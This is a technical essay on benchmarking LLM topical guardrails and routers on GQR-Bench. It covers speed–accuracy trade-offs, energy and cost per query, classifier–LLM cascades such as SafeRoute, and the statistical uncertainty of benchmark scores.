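A guardrail is on the Pareto frontier if no other guardrail in the comparison is at least as good on both speed and accuracy and better on one. In the 2025 results for single queries, the frontier consists of fastText, the SVM on bge-small embeddings, WideMLP and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini is not on the frontier because Llama is ten times faster and scores slightly higher, and BERT is not because the SVM is faster and scores far higher.

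The frontier depends on the test conditions. In batches of 256, XGBoost on bge-small embeddings joins it, between fastText and the SVM. It also depends on the measure of accuracy. With expected error in place of the GQR-Score, a 5% OOD share and equal costs, only fastText and the SVM remain, because the SVM has a lower error than every slower guardrail. (This relies on the SVM keeping its very high ID accuracy with real users.)

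Combining speed and accuracy into one number hides the choice between points on the frontier. Suppose a benchmark subtracts w points from the GQR-Score for every millisecond of latency. Llama scores 3.93 points more than WideMLP and takes 59 ms longer, so the choice of w determines which ranks higher, with Llama ahead only if w is below 0.066. Dividing the score by the latency is worse, since fastText would score about 600 times higher than Llama, and a faster guardrail that labelled queries at random might beat both.

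A guardrail's owner usually has a latency limit rather than a fixed rate for trading accuracy against speed. Of the 2025 guardrails, WideMLP has the best GQR-Score if the limit is 10 ms, and Llama has the best if it is 100 ms. The benchmark can publish the full plot of score against latency so that readers can apply their own limits.

### Router latency beside the main model's

If the main model takes two seconds to answer, WideMLP adds 0.2% to the user's wait, Llama 3%, a gatekeeper with the slowest optimised prompt 14%, and GPT-4o-mini 33%. Few users would notice the 59 ms between WideMLP and Llama, so a 17-fold difference in latency can greatly affect hardware costs while hardly changing the user's experience.

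The delay is a larger share of the wait if the main model displays its answer as it writes. If the first words normally appear after 0.4 seconds, Llama delays them by 16%. Starting the main model at the same time as Llama can hide the delay when there is only one main model, but a router has to finish before the system knows whether the tenant's question goes to law or finance. Starting all three specialists at once would triple much of the computation.

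### Energy

Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, measured the energy used on a task from German public administration, sorting public comments on the search for a nuclear waste site into 14 categories. The traditional classifiers were trained on 189 labelled comments, while 11 language models received only a prompt. Every model was tested on another 189 comments, over ten random splits.

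Energy use varied by more than six orders of magnitude. A linear classifier on sentence embeddings was the most accurate and used far less energy than any language model. Qwen 2.5 7B used a seventh as much energy as the 72-billion-parameter version and was 7 percentage points less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering used more energy and were less accurate than the others. The language models had no labelled examples, so the accuracy comparison is as uneven as the one in GQR-Bench, but this doesn't affect the energy figures.

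Latency alone would not have shown how hardware affected energy use. Adding graphics cards shortened the run but saved no energy, and sometimes increased energy use. The powerful H100 card was more efficient than older cards only for models that wrote long reasoning. For a model that writes just a label, as a gatekeeper does, the older V100 and A30 cards used less energy.

Zschache and Hartwig found that energy use rose almost linearly with running time on one cluster with a fixed number of graphics cards, so they suggest using running time as a proxy when energy can't be measured. The proxy is unreliable across different kinds of hardware, because a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor for 4 ms may use much less energy than a graphics card does in the same time. CodeCarbon, the software they used, had to estimate processor energy from the chip's rated maximum power and its utilisation.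 This probably overstated the traditional classifiers' energy use and so understated their advantage.

Srun and colleagues used the same software for routing among 14 subjects on A100 cards, with off-topic queries included.

| Router | Accuracy | Median latency | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-ModernColBERT | 72.35 | 16 ms | 1.5 mWh |
| mxbai-rerank-large-v2 (cross-encoder) | 74.71 | 60 ms | 6 mWh |
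| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.18 | 54 ms | 5 mWh |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.47 | 80 ms | 11 mWh |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.76 | 150 ms | 16 mWh |

Dividing energy by time gives an average power of 330 to 390 watts for all of these except Phi-4, which averages about 500, so running time is a rough guide to energy use here too. The most accurate router, Qwen3 32B, reached 86.88% accuracy but reasoned before answering. A 4-billion-parameter cross-encoder was about 5 points less accurate, but it was about 45 times faster and used about a fiftieth of the energy.

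The absolute amounts are small. A million queries to Llama at 5 mWh each would use 5 kilowatt-hours, or about $1.50 of electricity at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Latency also depends on the number of domains. The bge-large embedding router stayed at about 14 ms as the pool grew from 3 domains to 14, because it computes its description vectors in advance. The mxbai cross-encoder, which processes the query again with every description, went from 28 to 60 ms. Phi-4 went from 67 to 79 ms because its prompt grew. Latencies measured with 3 domains are therefore not a reliable guide for a system that will have 14.

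### Cost per correctly handled query

On OpenAI's current price list, GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the flagship models, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. A gatekeeper that reads 200 tokens and writes 5 would cost 2.25 cents per thousand queries. Adding 800 tokens of examples to the prompt would raise this to about 10 cents, though cached text is 90% cheaper. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning would add another 10 cents.

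These figures will go out of date. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of the previous Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. The new model costs half of that. A study using the price from before the cut would now overstate the input cost about tenfold. Token counts stay useful longer because readers can multiply them by current prices.

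*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the probability of success, which gives the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer by repeated attempts. A guardrail doesn't get repeated attempts, since nobody tells it that its first decision was wrong. The same division still gives the total spending per correct decision:

cost per correctly handled query = c / (1 − e)

Here c is the running cost per query and e is the share of queries handled wrongly. When 5% of queries are out-of-domain, GPT-4o-mini handles 95.3% of all queries correctly. If Luna had the same accuracy, a thousand correct decisions would cost 2.36 cents, compared with 2.25 cents if it made no errors.

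The formula treats a wrong decision as wasted computing and nothing more. When computing is this cheap, the consequences of errors matter far more, so it is more useful to add them:

total cost per query = c + e · L

L is the average loss from an error. Even if L is only one cent, a gatekeeper that is wrong 4.7% of the time loses 47 cents per thousand queries, about 20 times its running cost. WideMLP at a threshold of 0.99 is wrong 15.2% of the time and loses $1.52. Even if WideMLP cost nothing to run, the gatekeeper would be cheaper overall whenever L is more than about 0.02 cents. At one cent per error, the SVM loses only 20 cents, so at this OOD share it makes fewer errors than the gatekeeper and also costs less to run.

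Whether to self-host a model depends on how many queries it would handle. If a suitable graphics card rents for 50 cents an hour, it costs the same as Luna at about 22,000 queries an hour, or 6 per second. With less traffic, the card sits idle much of the time and the hosted model is cheaper.

One-off costs can exceed all of this. An owner without existing labels would need an estimated 240 hours to label 28,800 queries, which would cost $4,800 at $20 an hour. The same money would pay for more than 200 million queries to Luna. Adding a fourth domain to a classifier would cost another $1,600 in labels, while a gatekeeper would need only an edited description and some testing. Fine-tuning a gatekeeper may require an open-weight model, since OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer admits new users.

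### Cascades

A comparison between a small classifier and a large model leaves out an obvious competitor, which is to use both. In a cascade, the small model decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the large one. If it passes on a share r of the queries, then

mean latency = t(small) + r · t(large)

If WideMLP passes a fifth of queries on to Llama, this is 3.6 + 0.2 × 63, or about 16 ms. The cascade is faster on average than Llama alone unless it passes on more than 94% of queries. But while four fifths of users wait 3.6 ms, the rest wait 66 ms, slightly longer than with Llama alone, so the cascade doesn't improve 90th or 99th percentile latency in a test without queues. Under heavy traffic it could, because Llama would have far fewer queries to process.

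The published thresholds can be used to estimate roughly how well this cascade would do on GQR-Bench. Suppose WideMLP rejects queries that score below 0.75, accepts those that score 0.99 or more, and passes the rest to Llama. WideMLP alone would then route 84.49% of ID queries correctly and reject 73.33% of OOD queries. At least another 9.18% of ID queries and 17.92% of OOD queries would go to Llama. If Llama did as well on these as it does overall, the cascade would have an ID accuracy of at least 93.3%, an OOD rejection rate of 89.1% and a GQR-Score of at least 91.1. With 5% of traffic out of domain, its mean latency would be 10 to 13 ms.

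That is close to Llama's score of 91.67 and takes about a fifth of the time. The assumption is probably optimistic, because queries that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. If a benchmark published every guardrail's score and label for each query, anyone could calculate the actual accuracy of any cascade, rather than estimate it, without running a model.

Passing on the queries the small model is unsure of can waste calls, because the large model may get those queries wrong too. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a separate router to choose which queries to pass from Meta's safety filter Llama Guard 3 1B to the larger 8B version. Training examples were labelled 1 if only the large filter classified them correctly, and 0 otherwise. Few examples had the label 1, so the training set was enlarged with seven paraphrases of every example, labelled by the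 same rule. The router is a three-layer network that adds little time because its input is the small filter's internal representation of the text, which the filter has already computed.

They tested it on six datasets of harmful and harmless text. The timings below are for the 5,083 prompts from one dataset, ToxicChat, run on an A100 GPU in batches of eight.

| Method | Mean F1, six datasets | F1 on ToxicChat | Seconds for ToxicChat |
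|---|---|---|---|
| Small filter only | 0.672 | 0.311 | 33 |
| Large filter only | 0.750 | 0.485 | 149 |
| Random half to the large filter | 0.709 | 0.375 | 113 |
| Uncertain cases to the large filter | 0.739 | 0.457 | 94 |
| SafeRoute | 0.755 | 0.504 | 75 |

SafeRoute sent an average of 19.7% of texts to the large filter and matched that filter's F1 in about half the time. It can even score slightly higher, because the small filter is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. Its random baseline is worth copying, since any cascade gains accuracy just by using the better model more often.

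The routing could be improved. On one test set, WildGuardMix, a perfect router would have used the large filter on only 5.27% of texts and raised F1 to 0.815, compared with 0.709 for the large filter alone. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. A formatting mistake in the original experiments had changed the small filter's input for about 70% of the training examples. Lee and colleagues reran all the experiments, and their main conclusions held.

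A topical guardrail could copy the design, but its router would need training examples of the small model wrongly accepting OOD queries, as well as wrongly blocking or misrouting ID queries. GQR-Bench supplies no OOD queries for training, so a team entering such a cascade would have to collect or generate its own.

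## How much a difference in scores means

Gemma 3 27B leads the 2026 GQR-Bench results with a score of 96.01, and Llama 3.3 70B follows with 95.65. Anyone choosing between them needs to know whether a repeat of the test would rank them in the same order, which depends on what the repeat changes.

| Source of uncertainty | How to measure it | Do more queries from the same datasets reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
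| Which queries the test contains | calculate it from the results | yes |
| Which datasets the experimenter chose | test on more datasets | no |
| Random seed in training | retrain several times | no |
| Wording of the prompt | try several equivalent prompts | no |
| Serving software | run the model in another program | no |

Most published error bars cover only the source of error in the first row. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows with simulations that these error bars become less trustworthy as a test grows, because they shrink while the errors from other sources stay the same size. In two of its examples, the usual standard errors were 53% and 70% smaller than those that included the other sources.

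### The margin of error on a rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. If a guardrail gets a share p of n queries right, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

If many experimenters each drew their own n queries, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 46.09% of the 128 machine-learning questions, so its standard error is √(0.4609 × 0.5391 / 128), or 4.4 points, and the interval is 46.09 ± 8.6. The true rate could plausibly be 38% or 54%. Because GQR-Bench gives each of its seven OOD sets equal weight, this uncertainty could move the overall rejection rate by about 1.2 points either way. On HateXplain's 5,935 posts, Llama's rate of 97.99% has a margin of only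 0.36 points, which could move the overall rate by 0.05 points.

Llama's OOD rejection rate across all seven sets combined is 88.0 ± 1.3. The machine-learning set accounts for 87% of the variance, although it holds under 1% of the queries. Adding a few hundred questions to that set would improve the precision of Llama's score more than adding thousands of hateful posts.

The resulting margins of error on the GQR-Score are about 0.7 points for Llama and 0.6 for WideMLP. The gap between them is 3.9 ± 0.9, so a new draw of queries from the same sources would be very unlikely to reverse it. The gap of 0.06 between Llama and GPT-4o-mini is too small to show which is better.

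The top three models of 2026 score within 0.44 points of one another. The margin of error on the difference between any two of them is about 0.45, if we treat their scores as independent. Models with nearly equal scores can still behave differently. Llama 3.3 70B correctly routes 1.35 points more of the ID queries than Gemma 3 27B, while Gemma rejects 2.10 points more of the OOD queries. The margin of error on each of these differences is about 0.6, so both are probably real.

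The formula fails for scores at or near 0% or 100%. Llama 3.3 70B rejected all 128 machine-learning questions, so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a model with a true rejection rate of 97.7% would also reject all 128 about one time in twenty.

### Seven datasets are seven observations

These margins show how scores could vary with more queries from the same seven collections. But an owner usually wants to know how a guardrail will treat kinds of OOD query that nobody tested, such as requests for poems or holiday plans. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", on a wider population of similar ones.

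For a claim about new kinds of query, each dataset is one observation, however many queries it holds. The 5,935 posts in HateXplain show very precisely how Llama treats that dataset, but they are little evidence of how it would treat questions about holiday plans.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. With m queries per source, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

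1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two queries from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and found a median of only 0.034. Even a ρ that small would matter a great deal in GQR-Bench, where a set holds 1,922 queries on average. The factor would be about 66, and the 13,457 OOD queries would be worth about 200 independent ones.

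A bootstrap that resamples datasets puts a range on the result without a value for ρ:

1. Draw seven sets at random from the seven, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average the guardrail's rejection rates over the sets drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the averages.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the range is roughly 74% to 96%, far wider than 88.0 ± 1.3. Comparing two guardrails means drawing the same sets for both and averaging the differences. WideMLP's rejection rate is 3.25 points higher than Llama's on average, but the range is from about 9 points lower to 19 points higher. Llama's rate is higher on five of the seven sets, and WideMLP's average is higher because of the machine-learning questions. About a third of the resamples leave that set out, and Llama has the higher average in most of those.

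Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Qiu repeatedly drew small tests from SWE-bench and checked how often nominal 95% intervals, bootstrapped over whole repositories, contained the true score. They did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, and 53% with two. The sets in GQR-Bench are also not a random sample of off-topic traffic, since five of the seven come from research on abusive language.

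With only seven sets, counting wins also has almost no statistical power. If two guardrails were equally good, one of them would win on at least six of the seven sets 12.5% of the time. One would win all seven 1.6% of the time, so only that result meets the usual 5% standard. A benchmark with 70 sets of about 190 queries each would have no more queries in total and would support much stronger claims.

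The problem is worse for ID accuracy because each domain has only one source. Nobody can estimate how much accuracy varies between legal datasets, for example, so the margin of 0.4 points on Llama's ID accuracy applies only to more queries from the same three websites.

### Two guardrails on the same queries

Treating two scores as independent wastes information when both guardrails read the same queries. If a query is hard for one, it is often hard for the other, and those shared difficulties cancel out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between guardrails A and B as

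√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between their results, query by query. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs across many tests and found that the standard error of the difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. If this holds for GQR-Bench, the margin between the top models falls from 0.45 to about 0.3, and Gemma's leads of 0.36 and 0.44 would be just large enough to count.

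For results that are either right or wrong, McNemar's test does the same job with a table of four counts. It ignores queries that both guardrails get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number that only the first gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two are equally good, each of these b + c queries is like a fair coin toss, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. When b + c is large, the difference is significant at the 5% level if (b − c)² / (b + c) is above 3.84.

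Gemma 3 27B rejected 807 of the 860 tweets in OLID, and Gemma 3 12B rejected 799. The papers don't give the four counts, so the two columns below are invented, but both fit those totals.

| | If the models mostly make the same mistakes | If they mostly make different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 797 | 776 |
| Only 27B rejects (b) | 10 | 31 |
| Only 12B rejects (c) | 2 | 23 |
| Both admit | 51 | 30 |
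| Chance of so uneven a split | 4% | 34% |

The first column would be fair evidence that the larger model is better on such tweets, and the second would be almost none, even though the published rates are the same in both. McNemar's test still applies only to queries like those in OLID, so it can't replace the bootstrap over datasets.

### Seeds, prompts and serving software

A classifier's score depends partly on chance, for example on its starting weights and the order of its training examples. The GQR-Bench results give one score per trained classifier, with no spread over seeds, so WideMLP's 87.74 could be unusually high or low for that model. Retraining such a small network ten times would take little compute and would show whether the score is typical.

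Šléher and colleagues state that the 2026 results for language models come from single runs. Since the models always gave their most probable answer, another run with the same settings would probably change little, so agreement between such runs would be weak evidence that the score is stable.

The prompt is a bigger concern. DSPy's version without examples has nearly the same instructions as the 2025 prompt, with small changes such as "ood" in place of "Other". Yet switching from the fixed prompt to this version changed the scores of the seven optimised models by between 0.5 and 40 points. The median change, 4.1 points, is about nine times the gap between the top three. DSPy also changes the format of the reply, which Messing would treat as a separate design choice, so wording alone may matter less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, four prompts in Messing's study gave accuracies between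 83.9% and 85.3%. An experimenter could run each gatekeeper with five prompts that have the same meaning and report the range of scores.

The program that runs a model can also change its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models in six programs with the same weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware, always taking the most probable next token. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.30% in Ollama and between 84.15% and 84.53% in the other programs with a reported score. The largest gap for any model was 16.6 points. Most programs gave the same maths score in all twelve repeat runs, so repetition would not have revealed these gaps.

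Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings that adjust token probabilities. In a long answer, one changed token can alter everything after it. A gatekeeper writes only a single label, so the effect on routing may be smaller, but nobody has measured it on GQR-Bench.

### Llama 3.2 3B, tested twice

Llama 3.2 3B is the only language model in both GQR-Bench studies, so it can be used to check how well the scores reproduce. Its score fell from 41.72 to 30.67 entirely because its ID accuracy dropped from 26.37% to 18.11%, a difference of about 740 correct answers.

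If both studies used the benchmark's standard test set, the choice of queries can't explain the 8.3-point difference in ID accuracy. Even if each study had independently drawn 9,000 queries, chance would rarely produce a difference above 1.2 points. The hardware doesn't explain it either, since both papers describe the same computer.

The remaining possible causes of the fall are the prompt, the software and its settings. Both studies call their standard prompt "LLM-as-a-Router", so the wording was probably similar, though a small change in the labels might be enough to lower the scores. Model names in the 2025 paper follow Ollama's style, such as "Llama3.2:3b", but it is unclear whether the follow-up used Ollama or vLLM. If the team moved from Ollama to vLLM, the fall could be the kind of effect that Pape and colleagues measured. If they used Ollama both times, a new version or a different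 randomness setting could be responsible.

The model whose score changed by 11 points rejected most legitimate queries in both studies. A small shift in how readily it rejects queries can change many of its answers, and the harmonic mean then magnifies the loss. Other models' GQR-Scores are therefore not necessarily uncertain by 11 points. Gemma 3 27B may well be far more stable, but one run of each model isn't enough to establish a difference of 0.44 points.

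### The Llama Guard figures and per-query outputs

The 2025 paper's ID figures for the two Llama Guard filters, 34.21% and 22.56%, match their OOD averages, so one of the two tables is probably wrong. The error is most likely in the ID figures. The larger filter rejected only 0.10% of the general factual questions and none of the machine-learning ones, so it is hard to believe that it blocked 77% of ordinary questions about law, finance and health.

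Neither the project page nor the follow-up gives a corrected figure. The follow-up doesn't include the Llama Guard models, and Šléher and colleagues leave the models' ID accuracy blank on the project page. This isn't necessarily a retraction, because they also leave it blank for the NeMo Guardrails versions, whose figures in the 2025 paper don't have this problem. The column may not apply to either product, since neither chooses between law, finance and health.

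Readers can find some errors by recomputing scores from the rates in the paper. Doing this shows that the project page swaps the GQR-Scores of two classifiers built on word counts, 49.26 and 42.39. But readers can't recompute the Llama Guard ID figures, because the filters' decisions on individual queries haven't been published.

A file of per-query outputs would have one row for each of the 22,457 test queries, with the query's identifier, source dataset and correct label, and each guardrail's raw reply, final label and score. Readers could use it to compute the four counts for McNemar's test and the correlation in Miller's formula. They could also see which 740 or so answers Llama 3.2 3B lost, and whether it had rejected those queries or replied with something that wasn't a label. The GQR-Bench package loads the data and scores a new guardrail, but its description doesn't mention stored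 outputs from the guardrails already tested.

SWE-bench's maintainers publish such files, which record the tasks each submitted system solved, and Qiu used the results of 129 submissions without rerunning any of the systems. Ten randomly chosen submissions were enough to predict, usually within 3%, how much the typical score of the others would fluctuate when a 40-task test drew on two, four or eight repositories. With similar files for GQR-Bench, a team could work out how many datasets and queries a new comparison needs before paying for it.
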